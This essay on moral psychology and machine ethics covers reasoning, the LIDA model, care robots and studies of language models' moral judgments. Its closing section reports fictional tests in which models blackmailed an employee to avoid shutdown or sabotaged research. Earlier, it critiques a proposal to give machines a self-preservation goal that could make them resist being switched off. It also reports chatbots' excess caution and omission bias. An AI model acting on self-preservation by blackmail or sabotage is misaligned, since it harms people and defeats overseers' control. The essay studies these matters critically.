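Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think philosophers expect too much of people who reason alone. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that reasoning evolved so that people could justify themselves, persuade others and assess what others say. On this theory, it makes sense that people mostly find reasons for their own side, because someone else will look for the flaws. The theory also predicts that people will be more demanding when they judge another person's argument, since they risk being misled.

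Some of their best evidence comes from a study in which Emmanuel Trouche and his colleagues asked people to justify their answers to logic problems, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. Many of those who didn't notice the switch rejected the argument. Groups also do much better than individuals on some logic puzzles, because members who have the right answer can usually convince the others.

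Moral disputes rarely have an answer that everyone recognizes as right once someone explains it. A group that already agrees may just collect more arguments for its view. The theory fits the classroom experiments well, because the students met opposing arguments in discussion, but Haidt's view that arguments persuade by giving people new intuitions also fits them well. The evolutionary claim, even if true, would not limit what reasoning can do now, because a student who learned to find objections by arguing with classmates can later find objections to her own views when she is alone.

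### May's broad sense of reasoning

Joshua May defends reason more directly in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He argues that moral judgments come mainly from inference, much of it unconscious. People who hear that a nurse gave a patient the wrong drug consider whether the nurse knew, what harm the drug did and whether anyone else was to blame, perhaps within a second and without noticing the steps. May counts this as reasoning because they form one belief on the basis of others. He thinks feelings influence judgment mostly by affecting such inferences, and that feelings with no bearing on the case have little effect, as the disgust experiments suggest.

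May also challenges people who use psychology to debunk large parts of morality. They need to find an influence on moral judgment that is both powerful and irrelevant, but he thinks they usually find only one or the other. Disgust at a bitter drink is irrelevant but hardly changes anyone's verdict, whereas intent to harm has a large effect but is plainly relevant. The order effects on philosophers' verdicts about the lever are an awkward exception, since they were neither small nor relevant.

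The broad definition of reasoning has some support in ordinary usage. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which defines reasoning more narrowly, allows that people also "reason tacitly". The broad definition also matters in the dispute with sentimentalists. If moral judgments were only feelings of approval, it would be hard to explain why they depend so precisely on intentions, causes and the number of people who want a fishing hook. Hume could accept that people infer these facts before they feel anything. May has to show that no feeling is then needed to turn the facts into a verdict, and evidence of unconscious inference doesn't show that.

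May's argument against Haidt is mostly a redefinition of reasoning. Haidt defined reasoning as partly conscious and accepted that intuitions involve processing information. If May calls the same process unconscious reasoning, they still agree about what happened in the student's head. They disagree about how often conscious thought changes a verdict, and a broader definition of reasoning doesn't resolve that disagreement.

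Using "reasoning" in the wider sense can also make judgments sound better than they are. The man on the pavement who assumed the fallen woman was drunk because of her skin colour also made an inference. If reasoning only requires forming one belief on the basis of another, showing that people reason doesn't show that they deserve trust.

Saunders offers a way to defend reason without broadening its definition. Conscious reasoning might be unnecessary for most individual judgments but still necessary for children to develop moral judgment, or for adults to keep their judgments in good order. He compares the second role to changing a car's oil, since a car can run for a while without an oil change. Studies of quick judgments can't refute either claim. But he says judgments are in good order when they more or less make sense to oneself and others, and a bigot whose friends share his views could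 meet that standard.

Asking whether the process responds to reasons is more useful than asking what to call it, and experiments could help answer that question. Rachels argued against factory farming, so students who were following his argument should have been more willing to buy meat from animals they believed had lived well. Students who had only come to find meat unpleasant, or were copying vegetarian classmates, should have avoided that meat too. The restaurants at Riverside didn't advertise any such meat, so the receipts don't show which students were following the argument.

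## Designing a moral machine: the LIDA model and its rivals

The designer of a machine chooses the processes that go into it, so she doesn't have to infer how it reasons from indirect evidence. She must, however, decide which processes it needs.

In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), the ethicist Wendell Wallach, the computer scientist Stan Franklin and the philosopher Colin Allen explained how a machine could make moral decisions with LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent), a computer model of human cognition that Franklin's group was developing. They proposed that the machine include almost all the processes people use to make such decisions. They thought many moral decisions need no special moral faculty, only the processes people use to decide anything else.

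### One decision in LIDA

LIDA follows the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that many specialized processes run in the brain at once, mostly without awareness, and compete for attention. The content that wins becomes conscious, in the sense that all the other processes receive it and can respond to it. Wallach and colleagues did not claim that a machine built this way would feel anything.

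Their main example is an employee who has learned to use Photoshop at work and feels an urge to copy it onto her computer at home. LIDA represents her mental life as a series of short cycles. Each lasts about 0.3 seconds, but they overlap, so five to ten take place every second. A cycle has five main steps:

1. Perceptual memory identifies what is in front of her. It stores feelings in the same network as objects and situations, each with a positive or negative value, such as her liking for the program.
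2. The workspace combines these items with related memories into a model of her situation.
3. Small programs called attention codelets each pick out part of that model, and the parts compete. Strong feelings help a part to win.
4. The system broadcasts the winning part to all its other processes.
5. Procedural memory, which links acts to circumstances and expected results, supplies acts that fit. Feelings make some of them more likely, and the system selects one.

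Most decisions end there. But the employee has never copied software and has no ready response, so she deliberates. Wallach and colleagues took their account of deliberation from the psychologist William James. One codelet brings up the proposal to copy Photoshop, which starts a timer. Her memory links copying to stealing, so the proposal retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal". A second codelet then raises the objection that copying would be stealing, which stops the timer. A third brings up the point that she would use the program for work, which starts the timer again. If it runs out before another objection appears, she will almost certainly copy the program.

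She can't argue with herself forever, because an idea loses strength each time it wins attention and the timer gets shorter with each restart. If the timer starts at 4 seconds and each restart shortens it by a quarter, then after five restarts an objection must appear within about 0.95 seconds (4 × 0.75⁵) to stop her.

This is a worrying way to end an argument, because the objection that copying is stealing weakens with repetition, whether or not it has been answered. Rules with strong links to shame or fear last longer, so the outcome depends heavily on how strongly she feels about them. Hume might have found this realistic, but an engineer doesn't have to build a machine that works this way.

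If the rule keeps prevailing in similar cases, the system forms a narrower one, such as "don't copy software without a licence". Negative feelings become attached to this narrower rule itself, and it eventually blocks the proposal before deliberation starts. Deliberation has then produced something like an intuition, much as Fine argued it does in people.

Wallach and colleagues use driving to distinguish four ways of selecting an action.

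| Way of selecting an action | Example | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, which bypasses attention | Swerving when a car cuts in | Under 50 milliseconds |
| Automatic action | Small corrections on a straight road | Five to ten a second, or faster |
| Choice within one cycle | Turning left at the right street | Five to ten a second |
| Deliberation | Planning a route to the airport | Seconds or much longer |

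### What ran and what stayed on paper

LIDA's predecessor, IDA, was a working program that found new postings for American sailors. Parts of LIDA were also running by 2010, but others existed only as designs. The team had not yet designed the process by which LIDA would learn what to pay attention to, or implemented the one that would end deliberations that went on too long. LIDA also lacked a theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. The designers had postponed language until everything else was running, whereas the field has since made some of its fastest progress by starting with language.

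The Photoshop example therefore describes what the design should do, not a decision that a program had made. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) acknowledged in *Consciousness and Ethics* that nobody had fully implemented LIDA or any other system with general intelligence, so they could not know whether LIDA would cope with complex surroundings. They also left open whether a number that stands for a feeling can do everything a bodily feeling does. Their proposal is useful mainly as a list of the parts that a humanlike moral agent might need.

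### Rules, learning and faculties beyond reason

In earlier work, Wallach and Allen distinguished two ways to build a moral machine. A top-down designer starts with an ethical theory or a set of rules, such as utilitarianism or the Ten Commandments, and works out how to program it. A bottom-up designer lets the machine try things, rewards it for good behaviour, and relies on it to learn.

Top-down machines need a lot of knowledge about people and the effects of actions, and some way to tell when they have enough. Bottom-up machines may learn the wrong lesson from their rewards. Wallach and Allen therefore favoured hybrids, which use learned responses to suggest actions and principles to check them. LIDA is a hybrid because its feelings come from experience and some of its objections come from rules.

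They also thought that many machines would need "suprarational" faculties, meaning abilities beyond reasoning. These included emotion, empathy, sociability, a theory of mind and a body that interacts with its surroundings. In a talk, Wallach (2007) said that a system managing driverless trains or investments might not need a body, but one dealing directly with people often would.

In his review of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Peter Danielson says they gave up on top-down design too early. He points to a program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya that applies the doctrine of double effect to trolley cases and produces reasons that people can follow. He also doubts that human ethics is the right model, because we know little about how to construct it and a machine with one job may need only a simple morality. For now,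 he expects designers to find a more useful model in the trained dog, which can follow some rules while its owner remains responsible for it.

### Learning a principle from ethicists

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson (2010) left emotion out of their design. They programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to act on an ethical principle that a computer can extract from examples of acceptable behaviour.

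They had developed the method on a medical dilemma. A patient refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change his mind. The worker has duties to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harming him and to do him good. The program scored how far each option satisfied or violated each duty, from +2 to −2, which gave 18 possible cases. It derived a principle from ethicists' verdicts on four of them, and this principle gave the right answer in the other 14. Under this principle, the health worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or lose a great deal of benefit.

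The Andersons then applied the principle to a robot that reminds old people to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. As the hours pass, the expected harm grows until it justifies a reminder, and later a call to the doctor.

They accept that a moral agent must take suffering into account, but doubt that it must be able to suffer. They also point out that emotion often stops people from doing what they know is right. The principle is clear and anyone can check it, but a person first had to tell the program whether the patient was too frightened or in too much pain to decide freely. An experienced nurse might be able to tell from the patient's face, so the program may have left the emotional part of the work to its user.

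### Copying people and understanding them

Davenport (2014), in *Moral Mechanisms*, argues that human biology need not constrain artificial moral agents. He assumes that thinking is a form of computation, so a machine made of other materials could do it too. He also argues that morality serves the well-being of a social group, whatever its members are made of. Even if he is right, a moral machine may still need something that functions as feelings do in humans. Davenport counts an act as moral if it fits the norms of the agent's group. This test is too weak, because a machine could pass it while stealing from outsiders if its group approved of that.

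In *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, Bello and Bringsjord (2013) want machine ethics to pay much more attention to how people actually judge. A machine that makes moral judgments needs concepts such as free will and personhood, but philosophers have no agreed account of these. Bello and Bringsjord therefore study people's everyday versions of these concepts. They used a computer model of mindreading, the ability to work out what others think and want, to explain people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility.

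They have a good case for making machines understand human moral psychology. If a patient asks whether her fall was her own fault, a robot with its own definition of "fault" will mislead her. But a machine can predict how people will judge without judging as they do, just as a card player can predict that an opponent will panic without panicking herself. Wallach made this distinction about emotion in his 2007 talk. He said that many early systems would need no emotions of their own, but that a robot caring for old people must be able to read the confusion on their faces.

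*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* gives two more reasons to model people. A robot with excellent principles will still act badly if it misreads the situation, and it has to deal with people who don't meet their obligations. If the nurse was supposed to give the evening dose and the robot assumes she did, the patient may miss it.

### Reflex and instinct

In people, reflexes protect the body before there is time to think, and recoiling from a cry draws attention to someone in trouble. A robot that lifts patients also needs speed, because it must let go at once if it traps an arm. LIDA's alarms would provide for this, but a pressure sensor and a switch could do the same job without any distress. Sometimes a designer can remove the danger. Danielson's example is the lift, a driverless train whose enclosed shaft keeps people off the track.

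People find a cry hard to ignore. A similar response would be useful in a robot, but a robot that stopped at every cry could not change a dressing. Wallach and colleagues expected a moral LIDA to need codelets for facial and vocal expressions. These could bring the cry to the system's attention and leave the rest of the system to decide whether to carry on.

Instincts give people goals before they have learned anything. A machine also needs starting goals, and Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think it should have one of its own. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they object that researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?" Living things have to keep themselves alive, and Man and Damasio want self-preservation to be an overriding goal for machines too. On this view, nothing can matter to a machine unless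 it has something at stake. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, in Science News, explains feelings as signals that something needs repair and says a machine that could sense its own vulnerability would act to protect itself.

Perhaps a being that can't be harmed can't fully understand harm. But a machine built to Man and Damasio's design could care about its own survival without caring about anyone else's, and it would have a reason to resist people who wanted to switch it off. Danielson notes that robots are expendable, so a military robot can't plead self-defence for threatening a civilian, as a soldier can. Giving the robot a stake in its own survival would weaken this advantage over soldiers.

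Others think a machine's lack of human instincts is one of its main advantages. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) presents eight researchers' separate views on why anyone should build such machines. In it, the Andersons argue that evolution led people to favour themselves and their groups, and that designers can leave this bias out. Alejandro Rosas likewise says that humans have both selfish and impartial tendencies built in, and that machines should have only the impartial ones.

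The Andersons' care robot suggests how a machine could do without a survival instinct. It has to keep its battery charged, but only to carry out its duties to the patient. Such a robot would have no reason to save its last ten minutes of power if the patient needed them. But even without inherited selfishness, a machine that learns from people can pick up their favouritism.

### Intuition and bias

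The best argument for machines that learn from cases is that intuition lets people use more experience than they can put into words. No designer could easily write down what the experienced nurse knew about sick babies, for example. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die, and it gave plausible verdicts on new cases. But he concluded that an agent also needs principles, because it must be able to question the judgments it started with.

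The Andersons object that a machine without principles can't justify what it does. Alan Winfield, a roboticist and one of Poulsen's co-authors, thinks an old person should be able to ask a robot "why did you just do that?" and get a plain answer. But if Haidt is right, people often make up such answers after deciding, and a machine could too. An explanation is useful only if the stated reason influenced the decision. A designer can test this by changing the fact cited in the explanation and checking whether the decision changes.

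Greene's two conditions for a reliable intuition, representative examples and the right feedback, also apply to machines that learn moral verdicts. Medicine may meet these conditions better than war, where the people harmed often have no say in the feedback.

Bias has no useful function, although some biases are side effects of useful shortcuts. Nobody argues for building biases into a machine, but LIDA might acquire several. Wallach and colleagues warn that the agent may automatically associate negative feelings with people outside its group, and they hope that principles will correct this. LIDA's workspace also keeps traces of recent situations, so one case could affect its judgment of the next, just as earlier cases affect philosophers' judgments of later ones.

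A moral machine needs data on people's biases. With data on how wording affects choices, it can tell a patient both how many people survive an operation and how many die. Its own recommendation should be the same in either wording. But it could also use the data to manipulate her by choosing whichever wording gets her to agree, so a designer who provides the data also needs to restrict its use.

### Habit and passing states

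Habits save attention and make routine good conduct dependable. Burr and Keeling, in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, suggest that artificial agents would benefit from switching between model-free and model-based learning, because planning is slow and the world may change before the plan is ready. An agent could rely on habit in familiar situations and plan only in new ones.

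Faster computers weaken this argument, since a machine may have time to work out what a person would do from habit. It can also store a rule immediately, without weeks of practice. LIDA could also keep a habit after the reason for it has gone, like the girl who never hits her brother and so never learns that it has become harmless. If a rule keeps blocking the idea of copying software, the employee may never discover that her new licence allows a second copy at home. Someone would have to tell her, or the system would have to reconsider old rules from time to time.

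The philosopher Jakob Stenseke is more optimistic about learned dispositions. His thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), applies virtue ethics to machines, which would develop traits through experience instead of only following rules. This suits traits such as generosity, which rules capture badly. But it also faces Aristotle's difficulty with the boy who shares his sweets because his father is watching. A machine rewarded for sharing may learn to share only when it expects a reward.

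States of mind such as hunger and hurry direct effort to whatever is urgent. Machines have urgent needs too, and LIDA has a built-in version of hurry. As a deadline approaches, it gains strength and shortens the timer, so the agent decides with objections still unanswered. Any agent that has to act in time needs a limit like this. But the behavior of the seminary students suggests that hurry can also stop people from noticing that someone needs help. A designer can separate these effects by letting a deadline cut short the comparison of options but never the check for whether anyone is hurt.

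Moods are harder to defend. In LIDA, feelings also affect how the agent carries out an action, just as an angry person may squeeze a can too hard. This is accurate psychology but undesirable in a robot that lifts patients. A machine can represent urgency or danger with signals that affect only the relevant decisions. Its designers would still have to check for unintended effects similar to the judges' decline, such as worse decisions at the end of a long task.

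### Reasoning

People reason when a situation is new, when their responses conflict, or when they have to justify themselves to others. A machine that works among people will face all these situations. Suppose an old man asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. The robot has to weigh his freedom to choose against his health, and the answer may depend on his medicines, his doctor's instructions, or whether he is dying and only wants to be comfortable.

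The philosopher Erica Neely, another of Poulsen's co-authors, points out that the answer also depends on what the robot is for. If it exists only to fetch things its owner can't reach, it should bring the wine, because, like a grabbing tool, it shouldn't deliberate about what to pick up. Poulsen opposes giving moral judgment to a breathalyser that prevents drunk people from starting their cars, because it might then let a dangerous driver start the car. A simple device with a clear safety rule, or a machine under close human control, may not need moral reasoning.

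People can inspect explicit reasoning, but this can also make it easy to attack. Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. LIDA might be harder to corrupt in this way because it spreads values across many feelings and memories, but this would also make it harder to check.

A reasoning machine still needs premises. The Andersons' program could balance three duties because people had already chosen the duties and agreed on the verdicts. The Andersons accept this limit and say that machines should not act on their own where people have not agreed on what is right. That rule is sensible for a robot that reminds people to take their pills, but it helps less in emergencies, because waiting for agreement is also a choice with consequences.

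### Whether a machine can act for moral reasons

A machine that always did the right thing might still not do it for moral reasons. The philosopher Steve Torrance argues that only living organisms can be genuinely sentient. He thinks artificial humanoids will probably lack the empathy that moral agency requires, however well they behave.

Wallach and Allen aim for what they call functional morality, a machine's ability to judge whether its possible actions are acceptable and adjust what it does to avoid causing harm or neglecting duties. Wallach and colleagues take Torrance's view seriously and accept that a machine without empathy may fail at some moral tasks, but not all. The Andersons similarly think a machine can do the right thing and justify it without being morally responsible for it.

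Beavers (2011) objects that this approach changes what morality is. If a moral agent is anything that produces the right behaviour, conscience and accountability become optional, which he regards as a kind of ethical nihilism.

Kant's shopkeeper deals fairly only for the sake of trade, so he might cheat a child if he were sure nobody would find out. His motive matters to his customers, as well as his behaviour, because it affects what he would do in other circumstances. A functional account can include motive in this sense. Designers can test whether a machine still protects a patient when it expects no reward and believes nobody is watching. If it does, and if its behaviour changes when the patient's interests change, her interests are guiding it, whether or not it feels anything.

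That answers part of Beavers's objection but leaves out accountability. Davenport rejects the claim that a robot can't be responsible because it only follows its program. A learning robot, he argues, acquires new rules from experience, much as a child does. He holds the manufacturer responsible for the hardware and the learning process, but says that only the robot is to blame if it picked up its rules from its own experience. The Andersons prefer to hold its designers and builders responsible. Their answer seems better, because designers can often influence what a robot learns from and can correct it when it goes wrong. Blaming a robot that has injured a patient would also neither compensate her nor give its makers a reason to build the next one more carefully.

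## Language models: what training on human text reproduces

Wallach and Allen wanted designers to choose which human faculties a moral machine should have. The developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, made no such choice. They trained the models on enormous amounts of text, mostly written by people, without following any theory of moral psychology. The models are therefore a good test of which human patterns a machine can pick up from writing.

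Training on human text is most likely to reproduce verdicts, excuses and arguments, because people write them down. People also write about hunger, but a model trained on text about judges who get hungry before lunch doesn't get hungry itself, so if its judgments resemble theirs, the cause must be different.

### How developers train a language model

The first stage, pretraining, consists of prediction. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A training program checks these probabilities against the token that actually comes next and measures the error as

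−ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If p was 0.2, the error is about 1.61. The program then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make p higher next time. At p = 0.5 the error would be about 0.69. After many rounds of this, the model can continue almost any text, including an argument about stealing a drug. The argument may be good or bad, because pretraining rewards only the prediction of what the writer wrote.

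Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which people or other models score its answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A pattern in its moral judgments could therefore come from the original text, the example answers or the scorers' preferences.

### Answering "no" twice

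In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to GPT-4o and other models of its generation. The models showed a stronger preference for doing nothing (omission bias) than the people did. Most models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, notes that both distortions seem to come from training the models as chatbots.

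In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the question is whether you will have your friend kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Someone who wants the deer to die quickly should answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and someone who wants it to live should do the reverse. The team counted answering no to both as omission bias, because the deer then lives in the first version and dies in the second.

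| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of internal numbers. The larger model in each family showed much less omission bias, so the bias may be smaller still in the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The percentages also overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate was 30% on those dilemmas and 17% on dilemmas picked at random from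 the full set.

In this design, doing nothing always means answering "no". A model that merely tends to say "no", as Cheung's did, would get the same score as one that is reluctant to act. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help separate the two, because then doing nothing means answering "yes".

Human omission bias appears often in writing, so a model could have learned it in pretraining. But if Cheung's team are right about chatbot training, the more likely cause is that assistants score well for being cautious. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study that points the same way. It found that training models to be helpful also makes them worse at imitating people. The models' omission bias may therefore resemble the human one without having been learned from human text.

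### Small changes in wording that change the facts

A change in wording should sometimes change a moral verdict if it changes the facts described, but not otherwise. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond to such factual changes as people do. They altered a few words in each of 30 descriptions of behaviour from earlier research, in which a model's ratings had closely matched people's. They then had 374 Americans and four models rate the original or altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama with extra training on people's answers in psychology experiments.

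| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.8 | −4.0 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | +1.2 | −1.6 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 | +3.9 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | +3.8 |
| Giving someone a coat when it is cold | +3.1 | +3.0 |
| Giving someone a coat when it is warm | +1.4 | +3.5 |

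The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original descriptions, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. People changed their ratings by an average of 2.2 points, Llama and Centaur by about 1.2, and GPT-4o mini by 0.4.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize from how similar two texts look, not from what they mean. This fits the results for GPT-4o mini well but those for Llama less well, since Llama's responses shifted with many of the changes, though not as people's did. The original descriptions may also have been in the training data, in which case the near-perfect match on them was partly due to memorization.

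All four models are old, and a current model may well notice the word "rightfully". Missing the word also wouldn't prove that a machine had produced the ratings, because a bored volunteer skimming the questionnaire would miss it too.

### Families, suffering and the narrator's feelings

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed moral dilemmas in ways that many people would consider morally relevant. They gave 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, dilemmas in which the agent could do good by breaking a moral rule. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the gang leader who kidnapped them. The researchers then stressed the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the agent's own family.

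Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people who answered a survey on 20 of the dilemmas also became more willing. On average, the models responded most to the stated benefits and least to the family tie. People showed the opposite order, with shifts of 12 points for the family tie, 11 for suffering and 8 for benefits.

One possible reason for the difference is that people who defend a choice in writing mention the lives saved more readily than they mention that one of those lives was their sister's. But the survey was small, and gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

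A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor predictor of whether its answers would change as theirs did when the dilemmas were altered. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model built on Mistral 7B, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, while GPT-4o mini agreed on 65%. But when the researchers added suffering, OpenHermes's answers tended to shift most on the same dilemmas as people's did, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

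Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, studied feelings less closely related to the act. They took 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and used GPT-5.1 to add an emotion to each. For example, a man who has cut his daughter off from the internet reports doing so with relief or sadness. Models rated how acceptable the behaviour was from 1 to 7. Four people rated 100 of the same situations.

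| Who rated | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Another test compared reasonable claims, such as expecting a boyfriend to buy dinner on one's birthday, with unreasonable ones, such as expecting it after cheating on him. Adding a negative emotion made Llama 3.1 8B rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of cases. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 3% or 4% of cases.

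Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the systematic shifts that models do. Their conclusion probably holds for the small models, but GPT-5.1's shifts were no larger than those of the four people. The comparison is also uneven because each person rated all three versions of a situation and may have noticed that only the feeling had changed, while the models rated each version separately.

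The feelings in this study are the narrator's, whereas in the experiments with bitter drinks the person judging felt disgusted. A narrator's feelings can be evidence about him. Remorse made the models more lenient, perhaps because people who regret what they did tend to be forgiven in human writing. A sensible judge might also be more lenient toward a narrator who showed remorse.

### High-minded reasons

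Language models also write justifications, often very good ones. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six dilemmas, including the one about Heinz and the drug, to 13 models ranging from Ministral 8B to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. They collected more than 600 answers, and other models then sorted the justifications into Kohlberg's six stages.

| Kohlberg's stage | Models' answers | People, roughly |
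|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: punishment and self-interest | 1% | 15% |
| 3: other people's approval | 3% | 15% |
| 4: law and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5: rights and social contract | 55% | 15% |
| 6: universal principles | 31% | 5% |

Model size made only a small difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. If models developed as Kohlberg thought children do, the smaller ones should have given more answers from the lower stages. Kasat and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to use the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. They call this "moral ventriloquism".

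Their main evidence is that some models gave stage 5 and 6 justifications for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, which had extra training in reasoning. Across all the models, reasons and choices were still fairly closely associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. A person at any of Kohlberg's stages might say that Heinz should steal the drug, so it isn't clear what a stage 4 choice would be. Kasat and colleagues also treat it as suspicious that models reason at the same stage about all six dilemmas. But a human rights lawyer might appeal to rights in every one and still think carefully about each.

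The researchers accept that answers alone can't prove their explanation. They also see a risk of circularity, since post-training rewards appeals to rights and principles, which Kohlberg's top stages describe. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat an eloquent justification as a sign of good judgment.

### What lies behind matching verdicts

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and, depending on the version, keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character across these versions in the same order as people did. But they described the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models,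 judgments of character were also less closely related to the doctor's competitive motives than they were in people. A psychologist who used these models in place of volunteers would get the ranking right but could be wrong about what produces it.

Researchers can also look inside a model, which they can't do nearly as precisely with a person. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models of 7 to 70 billion internal numbers from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. As a model reads, each layer of it produces a long list of numbers called activations. The team averaged the activations for stories about one moral concern, such as care, and subtracted the average for stories about other concerns. The result, v, is a direction that stands for care inside the model. They then added some of it to the activations, h, while the model was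 answering a question:

h′ = h + αv

Increasing α, which sets the strength of the directions, shifted the model's answers further as expected, and the same worked for fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The directions also distinguished Reddit posts that people had labelled as about these concerns.

Models already had this structure after pretraining, and post-training changed only parts of it. This is good evidence that predicting text can teach a model to tell moral concerns apart. It doesn't show that the model relies on these directions whenever it gives a verdict, because a large enough change to any part of a system can alter its output. A model can also distinguish fairness from loyalty without giving weight to either.

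### Training on cases and training on reasons

Aristotle thought people become just by doing just acts. Developers have tried something similar by training models on examples of good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared this with training on examples that also explain the conduct.

In one fictional test, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Other tests gave models an incentive to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

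The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the tests. Then they generated new examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. In a third approach, a person facing a dilemma asked the AI for advice. The AI, which was not tempted itself, gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

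| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists them and explains why | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| AI advises a person with a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice was the most impressive because it worked with far less text and least resembled the tests. The model trained on it also did best in a broader set of checks. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released product, had been trained on cases like those in the tests. It hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases. Greene warned about this danger of unrepresentative examples.

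The examples with reasons were also cases, so the results don't simply show that reasons work better than cases. The researchers think that using both works best. The reasons may also explain only part of the improvement. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%. That step could have changed what the advice recommended as well as how it was argued. A cleaner test would keep every recommendation the same and replace the good reasons with irrelevant ones.

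Alternatively, the training may have changed the character the model plays. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude had treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of these texts was specifically about blackmail. If they are right, the model learned ideas about how AIs misbehave from human writing, as well as ideas about right and wrong.

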